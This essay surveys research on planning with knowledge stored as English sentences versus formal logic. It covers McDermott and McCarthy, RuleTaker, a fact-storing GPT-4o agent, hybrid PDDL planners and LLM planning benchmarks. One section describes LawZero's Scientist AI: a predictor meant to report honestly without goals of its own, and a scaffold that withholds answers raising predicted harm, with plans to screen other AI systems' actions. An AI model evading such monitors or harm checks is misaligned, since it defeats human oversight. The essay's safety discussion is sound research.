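Some researchers doubted that logic could capture common sense long before language models offered an alternative. In the 1980s, the "logicists" hoped to write down in logic what people know, and to decide separately how programs would use it. Reichgelt's (1987) review of the dispute included Pat Hayes, John McCarthy and Drew McDermott among the logicists. McDermott, who later released PDDL, turned against this approach in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987).

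The logicist plan makes sense only if much of thinking is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. McDermott argued that most thinking isn't deductive. Someone who finds an empty soda cup can guess how it got there, but what they know doesn't guarantee that the guess is right. McDermott also denied that people prove their plans will work.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, saw a narrower role for logic. They thought it was good for showing that a line of reasoning leads soundly to its result, but not for finding that line. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly have a language model propose plans and a validator check them.

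In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), John McCarthy defended logic but conceded that nobody yet had a formalism general enough to hold what people know, and that even toy worlds still posed serious problems. Common sense has to work without exact theories or measurements, and without a clear boundary around what matters. For example, someone with a watch can find the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof, timing its fall and using the formula s = ½gt², but recognizing that this is the right formula takes common sense.

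McCarthy thought McDermott was wrong about planning, arguing that within a model of the situation, people do something very like proving that a plan will work. They also need other kinds of reasoning to build the model and to judge whether it fits the world well enough. A plan validator checks whether the plan works in the model, but whoever wrote the domain has to build the model and judge its fit.

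McCarthy was also more hopeful about conclusions that a reasoner may later have to withdraw. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, count these "defeasible" conclusions among the main attractions of reasoning in sentences. Someone who knows that parrots and eagles can fly may conclude that birds can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning about ostriches. Formal methods can also handle such reasoning, although Yu and colleagues say they can't. Logicians have long had rules like "a bird can fly if it is not abnormal" and "an ostrich is abnormal", and a program that applies them does not infer that an ostrich can fly. The difficulty is that somebody has to list the abnormal cases in advance.

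McDermott's critique gives reasons to expect that logic will leave out much of what people know. The case for free text also requires showing that a program could use the same knowledge in English, which the critique doesn't do.

### A model that learned to follow English rules

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) provided early evidence that a program could reason from facts and rules written in English. They generated small sets of facts and rules in logic, used a formal reasoner to work out everything that followed, and put the results into simple English. One set includes the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and rough people are green. The question is whether Bob is green. As in PDDL, anything that doesn't follow counts as false.

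Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 examples each, with at most 16 facts and nine rules per example. The datasets differed in the maximum number of reasoning steps a question could require. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to answer each question true or false, a task on which guessing would score 50%. After training on questions of up to three steps, the model got 99% right on questions that needed four steps and 98% on those that needed five. A model trained on questions of up to two steps got only 43% and 37% on the same questions.

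A further test removed one sentence at a time. When the proof needed the missing sentence, the answer should have changed from true to false. The model's answer did change in 81% of about 20,500 such cases, whereas a theorem prover's would have changed every time. In the other 19%, the model kept a conclusion that no longer had support, which is the opposite fault to brittleness.

The model also had trouble with less familiar rules. On a hand-written set of 12 rules about an electrical circuit, the version trained to the greatest depth scored 77%. When crowdworkers rephrased the rules more freely, models that had not trained on rephrased examples scored at most 67%, but one that had also trained on them reached 99%.

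Those scores are now out of date, but a problem that Clark and colleagues raised remains. They wanted reasoning to be both rigorous and "soft", meaning tolerant of different wording and small gaps, and they admitted that, strictly speaking, these goals conflict. In one rephrased example, a worker turned the fact that Charlie is green into a sentence about Charlie's green teeth. The answer counted as correct still depended on Charlie being green, which doesn't follow from having green teeth.

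Strict reasoning can produce conclusions that look just as odd. Given only the rule that a car without gas doesn't work, their model would infer that the car isn't working, because it can't prove that the tank has gas.

### An agent that writes down what it learns

Clark and colleagues hoped that people would one day correct a system by telling it the fact it lacked. *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for those facts itself. Holt and colleagues assume that a language model already contains a lot of knowledge about how the world works and needs only a few details about the agent's current environment. The agent stores these details as "atomic facts", short statements such as "door Z is locked". Its language model, GPT-4o, never changes, so the list of facts holds everything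 the agent learns from one attempt to the next.

The list grows after each episode (one attempt at the task). The language model receives a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, along with the existing facts. It then writes the fewest new facts that would have improved its predictions. A second, optional prompt has the model remove duplicates. The example in that prompt lists the same hole twice, as `hole_at(1,1)` and `hole_at(row=1,col=1)`, and the model has to identify the two as the same fact.

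In the next episode, the facts go into three kinds of request to the model:

- The action proposer suggests up to four promising actions.
- The simulated world model takes one of these actions and predicts what the agent would observe, what reward it would get and whether the episode would end.
- The value estimator predicts how much reward the agent could still collect from a given situation.

A lookahead search combines the three. It simulates each proposed action, then the actions proposed after that, and so on to a depth of three. The value estimator scores the situations at the far end, and the search works backward from there. Each action gets a score

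Q = r − λ + γV

where r is the predicted reward, λ is a small cost per step, V is the value of the next situation and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the highest Q among its actions. The agent carries out the best first action, looks at what really happened and searches again.

With four actions at each of three levels, a single move can need 169 requests (21 proposals, 84 simulations and 64 value estimates), although the agent reuses saved answers when a request repeats within a search.

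The facts describe the world at the start of the episode, so they can go out of date, as the sentence placing both cups in the kitchen did. The model has to infer this from the recent history. Nothing forces its predictions to agree with the facts, either.

### Sixteen tiles of ice and holes

TextFrozenLake, one of the test environments, is a grid on which the agent must walk from the start (S) to the goal (G) over ice (dots) without falling into a hole (H). This is the board in a worked example that Holt and colleagues describe:

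```
S . H H
H . . H
H H . .
H H H G
```

The agent never sees the map and learns only what kind of tile it is standing on. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point if it falls into a hole, which also ends the episode.

On its first move, the agent went down, fell into a hole, and stored the fact "(1,0) is a hole", counting rows and columns from zero. With this fact, the world model can predict that moving down again would give a reward of −1 and end the episode, so with a step penalty of 0.01 the move scores −1.01. If the search gives the tile to the right a value of 0.9 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, moving right scores 0 − 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88. After three more falls, which added three more facts, the agent reached the goal on its fifth attempt in six moves, the fewest possible.

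Two simpler agents did worse on the same board. ReAct, which writes down a thought before each action but keeps no lasting record, failed in all 83 of its episodes and kept falling into the hole below the start. Reflexion, which writes a short lesson after each episode, reached the goal but later fell into a hole that it had already written a lesson about avoiding.

The list of facts also doesn't separate guesses from holes that the agent fell into, which is a weakness of the method. After later successful runs, the model added that (0,3), (2,0), (3,0) and (3,1) were holes. The agent can't have discovered this, because other holes cut those tiles off and every fall ends the episode. The task description gave the proportion of holes, which was 90% for this board, so the model was probably guessing. All four entries were right, and they did no harm because the agent can't reach those tiles,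 but on another board a wrong guess could rule out the only safe route. Still, anyone who reads the list next to the map can spot these entries, which would be much harder if the model had stored the same knowledge in its weights.

### How much the facts helped

Holt and colleagues compared the full agent with a version that keeps the facts but chooses actions as ReAct does, without lookahead. They also tested on CrafterMini, a small world in which a player gathers materials to make an iron pickaxe, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. Each completed ALFWorld task earns 1 point, so total reward there is the number of tasks completed. The first five columns show the total reward over 300 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column is an average over one run of each of the 134 ALFWorld test tasks.

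| Agent | TextFrozenLake, 4×4 | CrafterMini | ALFWorld A | ALFWorld B | ALFWorld C | All ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 | 10.4 |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| ReAct | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Reflexion | −61.1 | 87.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Random actions | −80.0 | −289.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

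The full agent has the highest average in every column. On the lake, ReAct did worse than random moves because it kept choosing the same fatal step. The three individual ALFWorld tasks are weaker evidence than their averages suggest, because the full agent's results varied so much between runs that its 95% confidence interval includes ReAct's average on each task. The difference is clearer over all 134 tasks, where the full agent averaged 10.4 ± 1.4 and ReAct averaged 5.0 ± 0.1.

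About two-thirds of that gain came from the facts alone, and the intervals for the two versions with facts overlap. This favors free text, since keeping a list of sentences takes far less work than making up to 169 requests per move. The facts didn't always help, though. On ALFWorld A, the version without lookahead had fewer than half as many successes as ReAct. The full agent also did worse than ReAct on more than a quarter of the 134 tasks, including 11 on which it never succeeded.

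Lookahead may matter more in larger worlds. On an 8×8 lake, facts alone scored 18 on a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the full agent scores 100. But each agent had only three runs, and the margins of error were ±90 for the full agent and ±156 for facts alone.

Changing the search settings gave mixed results. The standard setting, three steps deep with four actions per step, was the best of four on the small lake and on ALFWorld A but the worst on CrafterMini, where it scored 119 points against 334 for a search that considered only two actions at a time. These averages also varied widely between runs.

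The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of storing facts. Each agent attempted the same task in the same place many times, which favors any agent that remembers where things are. Reflexion also has a memory, but it typically kept only five lessons, while the fact list could hold 200 entries. Some of the difference may come from the amount of memory rather than its content.

### A bound on lost value

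Holt and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that good facts lead to good decisions. They model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. The agent sees only which facts are true in the current state, so it can't distinguish between states with the same facts.

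If the agent knows exactly how the simplified world behaves, the value it loses compared with the best possible policy is at most

2ε_sim/(1 − γ) + ε_plan

Here, ε_sim measures how much identical-looking states can differ in their rewards and in what happens next, and ε_plan measures how far the planner falls short of the best policy in the simplified world. An error of ε_sim at every step adds up to ε_sim(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_sim/(1 − γ). This total counts twice because the simplified world can give the wrong value for both the best policy and the one the agent chose.

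A real agent also has to learn how the simplified world behaves, and its predictions will have some error δ_model per step. This adds a third term:

(C₁ + C₂) δ_model/(1 − γ)²

The square appears because a wrong prediction about the next state affects all the rewards that follow, and the agent can make a new error at every step. Holt and colleagues don't give values for the constants C₁ and C₂.

If γ = 0.9 and all three errors are 0.01, the first formula gives 0.02/0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. The model error adds 0.01/0.01 = 1 times the sum of the constants, so if each constant is 1, the total is 2.21.

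On the small lake, the best policy earns its point on the sixth move, which is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 from the start. The worst policy falls at once and gets −1, so no policy can score more than 1.59 below the best. A bound of 0.21 on this loss would be a useful guarantee, but a bound of 2.21 is useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

The agent's default discount factor was 0.99, which makes the bound much looser. With the same errors, the first formula gives 2.01, already more than any policy on this board could lose, and the third term adds 200. The third term would fall below 0.1 only if the model's error per step were under 0.000005. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that the agent plans badly. The agent did well on the lake, but the bound can't explain why.

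### Predicates in the theory, sentences in the program

Applying the bound to this agent has a more basic problem. The program stores facts as sentences, while the theory defines a fact as a predicate from a fixed vocabulary, such as `obstacle_at((x,y))`, and describes each state by exactly the predicates that are true in it.

In the theory, the same state always has the same facts, and a missing predicate is false. But in the program, the list of facts for the starting tile was empty in the first episode and long by the tenth, although the lake had not changed. A missing sentence might mean that the tile is safe, or that the agent has never been there. The vocabulary isn't fixed either. The agent stored "(0,1) is ice" and later added "(0,1) is not a hole", and the language model has to infer that the second adds nothing.

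The guarantee therefore applies only to an ideal agent. For the agent that was run, the bound shows which kinds of error matter and how they add up over time, but it doesn't limit them, because their size is unknown. Holt and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are hard to measure. They also say that textual facts lack the precise meaning of symbolic predicates, which could make what the agent learns harder to verify.

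This would be easy to fix on the lake. A designer could declare a predicate `hole` with a row and a column, let the model fill in only the coordinates, and have a program reject any route through a known hole. The agent's instructions are already close to this. They call for short facts without duplicates and give `hole_at(1,1)` as an example. McCarthy had bet that anyone who found a better way to express common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic, and something like that happened in this small case.

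Choosing a fixed list of predicates is harder for a house, because the designer has to know beforehand what kinds of facts will matter. An agent that stores sentences isn't limited to what the designer thought of, so it can record that a cup is chipped or a door is closed even if nobody expected it to need either fact.

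## Designs that combine sentences with formal structure

The designer of a household robot can keep a sentence like "the blue cup is chipped" and still use formal methods by building a formal structure around it. One way is to give every sentence a true-or-false variable and have a program estimate how likely the sentence is to be true. Another is to use a PDDL-style planning domain and have a model supply the meaning of the few predicates that nobody could define in advance.

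### A variable for every sentence

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, takes the probabilistic approach in its Scientist AI system. The system's central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that receives a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

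The mathematics comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). They mainly aim to show that such a predictor would report its estimates honestly and would be unlikely to develop goals of its own. For this they need a probability distribution over English sentences, which is directly relevant to how a planning agent could represent its knowledge.

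They first sort strings of words into valid and invalid statements. A valid statement asserts something about the world that is either true or false, like the one about rain in Montreal. "Hello!" asserts nothing, and "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, so both are invalid. Adding context makes them valid, as in "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Similarly, "Put the cup over there" is invalid, but "At 10:05 a guest asked the robot to move the cup" is valid.

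Each valid statement s has a variable v_s, which is 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. The language is closed under "not" and "and", so queries can combine statements with these operations and then combine the results. They can also express "or", because "x or y" means the same as "not (not-x and not-y)". The language also includes statements about the Predictor's own released answers, so the Predictor can estimate what would happen if someone read them.

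The formalism has no logic beyond this, and nothing in it corresponds to the variable `?c` in the `pick` schema, which covers every cup at once. "Every cup is in the hall" is just another statement with its own variable, and no rule of the language connects it to the statements about individual cups. The formalism can negate a statement's variable, but it doesn't interpret the word "not" inside a statement. If x is "The cup is in the hall", then any consistent probability distribution gives not-x the probability 1 − P(x). But the English sentence "The cup is not in the hall" has its own variable, which the formalism doesn't identify with not-x. Bengio and colleagues add that a real Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution, so it would follow even the rule for not-x only approximately.

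Training pushes the Predictor toward a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the query's context, and Dₙ is a dataset of n statements known to be true. The prior P₀ assigns probabilities, before the data arrive, to a huge range of causal models, which are programs that compute each variable from other variables and random noise. Ideally, P₀ favors short programs. The data then shift probability toward the models that explain them best.

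### "Someone claimed x" and "x"

Most text contains claims that may be false, so a dataset of true statements can't simply include it. Bengio and colleagues want a preliminary step, called contextualization, to mark every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or something that has a proof. Everything else is a communication act, which records who wrote or said something, where and when. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would enter the data only as a statement made on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

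Suppose a guest writes to the robot, "The first cup is in the hall." The record that the guest wrote this is true even if the guest is wrong. The robot needs to determine whether the cup is there. This is a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't contain but that may help to explain them. During training, a second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record. Whenever the record contains a claim x, the Explainer has to include x itself among these statements, and the Predictor has to give it a probability.

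Some invented numbers show how this would work. Say that the cup is equally likely to be in either room, and that a guest would write the message 90% of the time if the cup were in the hall and 10% of the time if it weren't. The probability that the cup is in the hall is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If a second guest looks independently and writes the same thing, the probability rises to about 0.99, but if the second guest is only repeating the first, it stays at 0.9. An ordinary store of free-text facts would hold the same sentence twice in either case, and the language model would have to judge how much weight to give the repetition.

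The two kinds of record are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is neither a single measurement nor a theorem, so someone must have judged the evidence sufficient. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. By default, they treat a record as a communication act, which is a cautious choice for text. This default helps less when a camera misreads the cup's position, because a reading entered as a direct measurement is treated as certain.

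### Two sentences about one cup

Consider these two statements:

- A: "The first cup is in the hall."
- B: "The hall is where the first cup is."

In the two-cup domain, both become the single atom `(cup-at cup1 hall)`, so they can't disagree. In Scientist AI they are two variables, and the formalism doesn't exclude one being true and the other false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they don't build in logical constraints. Their example is an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. One causal model might compute the pounds from the kilograms and another the kilograms from the pounds, and no data could tell the two models apart. They also say that the system must learn when two programs are equivalent.

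A system could learn that A and B mean the same by seeing their truth values repeatedly agree. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, equally likely at first: either B always has the same truth value as A, or B is an unrelated coin toss. On each of ten days, the data settle both statements, and they agree every time. Agreement on all ten days was certain under the first hypothesis but had a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 under the second, so the coin-toss hypothesis now has a probability of 1/1,025. The chance that A and B disagree on the eleventh day is half of that, or about 0.05%. Each further agreement roughly halves this chance, but it never reaches zero.

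An error of 0.05% would seldom matter to someone who wants a cup, but it matters for a proof. The proof that the robot never holds two cups relies on g + h₁ + h₂ equalling exactly 1, where each term stands for one atom. A version of the proof that used sentences would have to cover every way of wording "the robot is holding the first cup", and it would fail if any two of those wordings could have different truth values.

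Separate variables help when two sentences are close in meaning but not identical. For example, a third statement, C, might be "Someone has put the first cup down in the hall." A and C agree except when the robot is in the hall with the cup in its gripper, the case that the PDDL author had to settle in advance. In that case, a Predictor could give C a probability near 0 and A about 0.6, because people would disagree about whether A is true. Bengio and colleagues ask for this behavior, which they call semantic coverage. The Predictor shouldn't confidently rule out the meaning the user intended, and any ambiguity should appear as uncertainty. A planning agent given the 0.6 could put the cup down, which would make both statements true.

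### What the accuracy argument assumes

In their main result on generalization, Bengio and colleagues treat the Predictor as a classifier that labels a statement "true" if its probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. The result covers observable statements whose truth can be deduced from the data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor's labels for these statements approach those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with unlimited data.

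"Deducible" here means that the probability given the data is exactly 0 or 1. In the coin-toss example, no finite number of agreements makes B deducible from A, so the result would cover the paraphrase only in the limit. The proof also assumes that more computation brings the Predictor closer to the posterior and that the data are informative enough, but it doesn't establish how much computation or information is enough.

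Most statements aren't deducible in this sense, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so they extend the argument to statements about probabilities. Whether the cup is in the hall may be uncertain, but "the posterior probability that the cup is in the hall is between 0.8 and 0.95" is a mathematical claim, which the prior and the data make either true or false. An agent can use such claims if it leaves a margin for error. If the Predictor's answer is within 0.03 of the posterior, an answer of 0.90 means the posterior lies between 0.87 and 0.93. Measuring the Predictor's error is still future work.

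All of this concerns probabilities, not whether the Predictor understands the sentences. For that, Bengio and colleagues rely on two assumptions and argue informally for each. The first is that, given enough data, the best explanations of what people write will include facts about the world as well as facts about other writing. The second is that the Predictor will read statements as people intend them. They also argue that their data format loses nothing, because one could recover a language model's next-word predictions from it.

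This could go wrong because nearly all the training data outside mathematics and the sciences would be communication acts, so the Predictor might learn that "x" means little more than "people say x". Bengio and colleagues reply that facts make explanations shorter. If a compound has some property, that single fact accounts for papers, forum posts and translations that would otherwise each need their own explanation. A misreading of x would also tend to conflict with paraphrases, contradictions and measurements elsewhere in the data.

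This argument is reasonable, but "most people believe x" is also a single hypothesis that explains many claims, so compression alone doesn't favor the fact over the belief. Measurements can separate the two, which makes the argument fairly convincing for cups and weather, where measurements are plentiful, and weaker for something like a person's motives. Bengio and colleagues call these premises empirical and propose ways to test them, such as pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about x or about someone's claim that x, but they report no experiments.

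### A threshold on predicted harm

The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to do with them. Before it releases an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event is if the answer goes out and how likely the same event is if it doesn't. The designers describe the harmful event in ordinary language. The scaffold then compares the two probabilities by their log-odds:

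increase in risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. A decrease counts as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates that releasing this number has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the scaffold withholds it. LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm if the number is withheld. If it were 10%, releasing the number would increase the log-odds of harm by 1.35. Log-odds are sensitive to changes in small risks, so a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 gives an increase of 2.30, although the harm is still very unlikely.

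A planning agent could use the same check on its actions. For example, the scaffold could check how much more likely someone is to get cut if the robot hands them the chipped cup. But the method assumes that doing nothing is the safe option, and a robot holding a pan of hot oil can't safely stop. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a safe default action and a separate analysis. They also warn that many releases could each stay below α and still add up to a serious risk.

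This check has an advantage over rules like those for the airline because it needs no list of dangerous predicates. But it is only as reliable as the Predictor's understanding of the sentence that describes the harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the whole safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and wants to use them first to screen the actions of other AI systems.

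### A planner with a predicate in plain English

Other researchers start with a working planner and add English only for what its vocabulary can't express. *Open-World Task and Motion Planning via Vision-Language Model Generated Constraints* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a banana near some other fruit. The planner handles the order of the actions and their geometry, including grasps, positions and collisions. It can work out that a milk carton is blocking the banana and has to be moved first. But it has no predicate for "near", so it can't represent the goal.

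Their solution is to give some actions an extra argument, a description in English, along with a predicate that tests whether the description is satisfied. For the action of setting an object down, the definition looks roughly like this:

```
detach(d: description, o: object, g: grasp, p: pose, q: configuration)
  constraints:    Kin(q, o, g, p), VLMConstraint(d, o, p)
  preconditions:  AtGrasp(o, g), AtConf(q), no collision at p
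  effects:        AtPose(o, p), not AtGrasp(o, g), HandEmpty()
```

`Kin` is an ordinary constraint requiring that the arm can reach the position. `VLMConstraint(d, o, p)` is true if placing object o at pose p satisfies the description d, such as "place the banana near the apple and pear". Kumar and colleagues call it an open-world predicate because nobody fixes its meaning in advance. This use of "open-world" is unrelated to the open-world reading of missing facts.

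A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, defines the meaning of each description by writing a short Python function, here `test_banana_pose(p)`. The planner runs this function on candidate positions instead of querying the model about each one. The model also writes a sketch of the plan, which may leave out steps. The planner must include the sketched actions in order but can add others, such as moving the milk carton. To enforce the order, the program adds an atom `Executed(i)` to the effects of the i-th action in the sketch and to the preconditions of the next one, and makes the last of these atoms part of the goal.

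Kumar and colleagues ran ten simulated tasks ten times each, using GPT-4o. Their system succeeded in 92 of the 100 runs. When GPT-4o instead wrote code for the whole plan and tried many positions, it succeeded in 14. Translating the instruction into the planner's existing predicates worked only on the three simplest tasks.

All eight failures came from three tasks. In the one with the most failures, the robot had to cook a strawberry in a pan and then put it in a bowl, but the model wrote a test that required the strawberry to be in both at once. No position could pass this test, so the planner found no plan. The system also carried out 19 instructions on a real two-armed robot, including one to throw away anything that wasn't vegan, but it failed on some variants of these tasks, most often because of errors in the robot's vision and control software.

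### Fixed rules around a language model's choices

Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, divide the work differently. An engineer writes a PDDL domain with ordinary predicates, which may be incomplete. A simulator or the robot's vision system determines which atoms are true, and a language model is responsible for the goal and for any decisions that the planner can't make. Their program repeats four steps:

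1. The language model translates the instruction into a PDDL goal.
2. A classical planner looks for a plan. If it finds one, the robot carries it out.
3. If there is no plan, or an action fails, the language model proposes the next action.
4. The planner checks that action's preconditions. If they don't hold, it looks for a short plan that would make them hold, and the robot carries that out before the proposed action.

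Suppose the robot is in the hall with the first cup in its gripper, and the language model proposes `pick cup2 kitchen`. Two preconditions are false, because the robot isn't in the kitchen and its gripper isn't free. The planner can repair this in two actions, either by dropping the cup and then moving to the kitchen, or by moving to the kitchen and dropping the cup there, which undoes the robot's progress. The preconditions don't mention the goal, so checking them doesn't show which repair is better.

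Byrd and colleagues tested the design on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, on 16 harder household tasks in the AI2Thor simulator, and on ten tasks for a four-legged robot with an arm. They compared it with the language model using ReAct alone and with a version that adds only the precondition check.

| Method | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | AI2Thor, GPT-4o-mini | AI2Thor, GPT-4o | Real robot, GPT-4o |
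|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 35.1% | 61.9% | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| With precondition check | 81.3% | 97.0% | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 7 of 10 |
| Full system | 99.3% | 98.5% | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 10 of 10 |
| Classical planner with a model-written goal | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 3 of 10 |

The precondition check accounts for most of the gain in simulation. When it was the only addition, 23% to 37% of the actions the language model proposed were invalid, and the planner could repair more than half of them. The models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. On ALFWorld, the full system left about 80% of the actions to the classical planner. On the harder tasks this fell to between 2% and 6%, because the engineers' domain couldn't describe what the tasks required. For instance, the robot had to work out how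 to cook an egg with a pan and a stove, but the domain had no action for cooking.

Byrd and colleagues claim that adding the formal parts loses nothing, since in the worst case the language model still does the planning, but their results don't quite support this. On the real robot, the version with only the precondition check failed three tasks that the language model had completed alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system completed one fewer AI2Thor task than the version without the overall planner. These differences could easily be due to chance, as each method had a single run per real-world task. But a precondition stricter than the world requires can block a good action, as the first draft of the airline rules would have done.

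### What survives when a model decides one predicate

To see which guarantees remain, suppose the robot should carry only clean cups. An engineer adds one precondition to `pick`, and a vision model decides whether it is true:

```
:precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (cup-at ?c ?r)
                   (gripper-free) (judged-clean ?c))
```

The proof that the robot never holds two cups still works, whatever the model answers. An extra precondition can only prevent actions, and `pick` changes the same atoms as before, so g + h₁ + h₂ is still 1 in every reachable state. More generally, adding a precondition preserves any property that holds in every reachable state.

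However, the validator can now confirm that the seven actions bring two clean cups to the hall only by assuming that the model correctly labeled both as clean. If the model wrongly labels a cup clean in at most 1% of the cases that the plan relies on, the chance of at least one such error is at most 2% for two cups. For 50 cups the bound is 50%, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee.

The planner also can no longer show that a task is impossible. If the model mistakes a clean cup for a dirty one, the planner will correctly report that the domain allows no plan, even though a plan would have worked in the kitchen.

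The result is much worse if the model's answer determines an effect. Suppose the model checks the gripper after each `pick` and its answer determines whether `gripper-free` is still true. One wrong "yes" makes the sum 2, and the proof no longer applies. A designer who wants to keep such proofs should therefore let models add conditions to actions but not determine the actions' effects.

Kumar and colleagues follow this pattern, since `VLMConstraint` appears only among the constraints. A bad test can lead the planner to put the banana in the wrong place, but the planner still rejects any position where the banana would collide with something in its geometric model. Having the model write code helps too, because the function always gives the same answer for the same position and a validator can repeat the check.

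Unlike an ordinary goal, the goal in their design can remain true after a later action undoes the intended result. The effects of `detach` record where the banana is, but not that it is near the apple. If a later action moved the apple, no atom would change to show that the banana was no longer near it. `Executed(i)` would remain true, because it records only that the robot performed an action.

In Byrd and colleagues' system, every action the language model proposes must satisfy its preconditions in the state the planner receives before the robot carries it out. The goal has no similar check, because the language model writes it. For a task like cooking an egg, the domain may have no atom for the desired result, and Byrd and colleagues had people watch and score those runs.

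A supporter of fixed predicates could object that these designs move the hardest part of the task to the one place the planner can't check. The rest of the banana plan may be provably correct, but the user asked for "near", and the meaning of "near" comes from a model. The formal parts might even make the plan look more trustworthy than it is.

Kumar and colleagues' results show that a fixed vocabulary doesn't avoid this problem. When they removed the generated tests, or translated the instruction into existing predicates, the planner often declared success on plans that didn't do what the instruction meant. With the tests, this happened only once. Most bad tests were impossible to satisfy, so the system reported failure and the robot did nothing. That is better than wrongly declaring success, but it may be partly due to the choice of tasks. The planner would accept a test that is too loose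 as readily as a correct one, and the version they tested couldn't notice a faulty test and write a new one. They suggest that an agent could add what it observes, or what a person tells it, to the original instruction and then plan again.

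## Can language models reason reliably without a solver?

Language models make mistakes when they reason alone, which is one reason to do the work of building formal structure around an agent's sentences. If a model could reason correctly by itself, there would be less reason to do this work, and an agent might as well plan directly from English. The alternative is a solver, which is any program that works out answers by fixed rules, such as a classical planner, an equation solver or a program for logic puzzles.

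Until about 2024, test results supported the view that language models need a solver to reason reliably. The best language models have since caught up with classical planners on standard planning tasks, at least when they receive the tasks in PDDL.

### Early failures in Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of tests that became the usual way to measure planning in language models. In its first results, GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model failed most of the block-stacking tests. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) added Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the block-stacking tests with disguised names. BLOOM, an open model, produced no correct plans on 50 disguised tasks.

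*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) summed up two years of such tests. It used 600 tasks with three to five blocks, each solvable in 16 actions or fewer. Ordinary language models solved at most 62.6% of them, and none reached 5% on the version with disguised names. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the prompt explained what each disguised name stood for.

They also tested o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version with random strings for names. On 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each. Running o1-preview on a hundred tasks cost $42, while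 running the planner cost almost nothing.

### 360 competition tasks

Five-block problems are small compared with those in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which have up to 477 blocks. The study used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new tasks generated for each so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Each model received the PDDL domain and problem, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program. VAL checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted.

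For comparison, they ran three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is an older planner often used as a baseline. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45. In the "disguised" columns, random strings replaced all the names.

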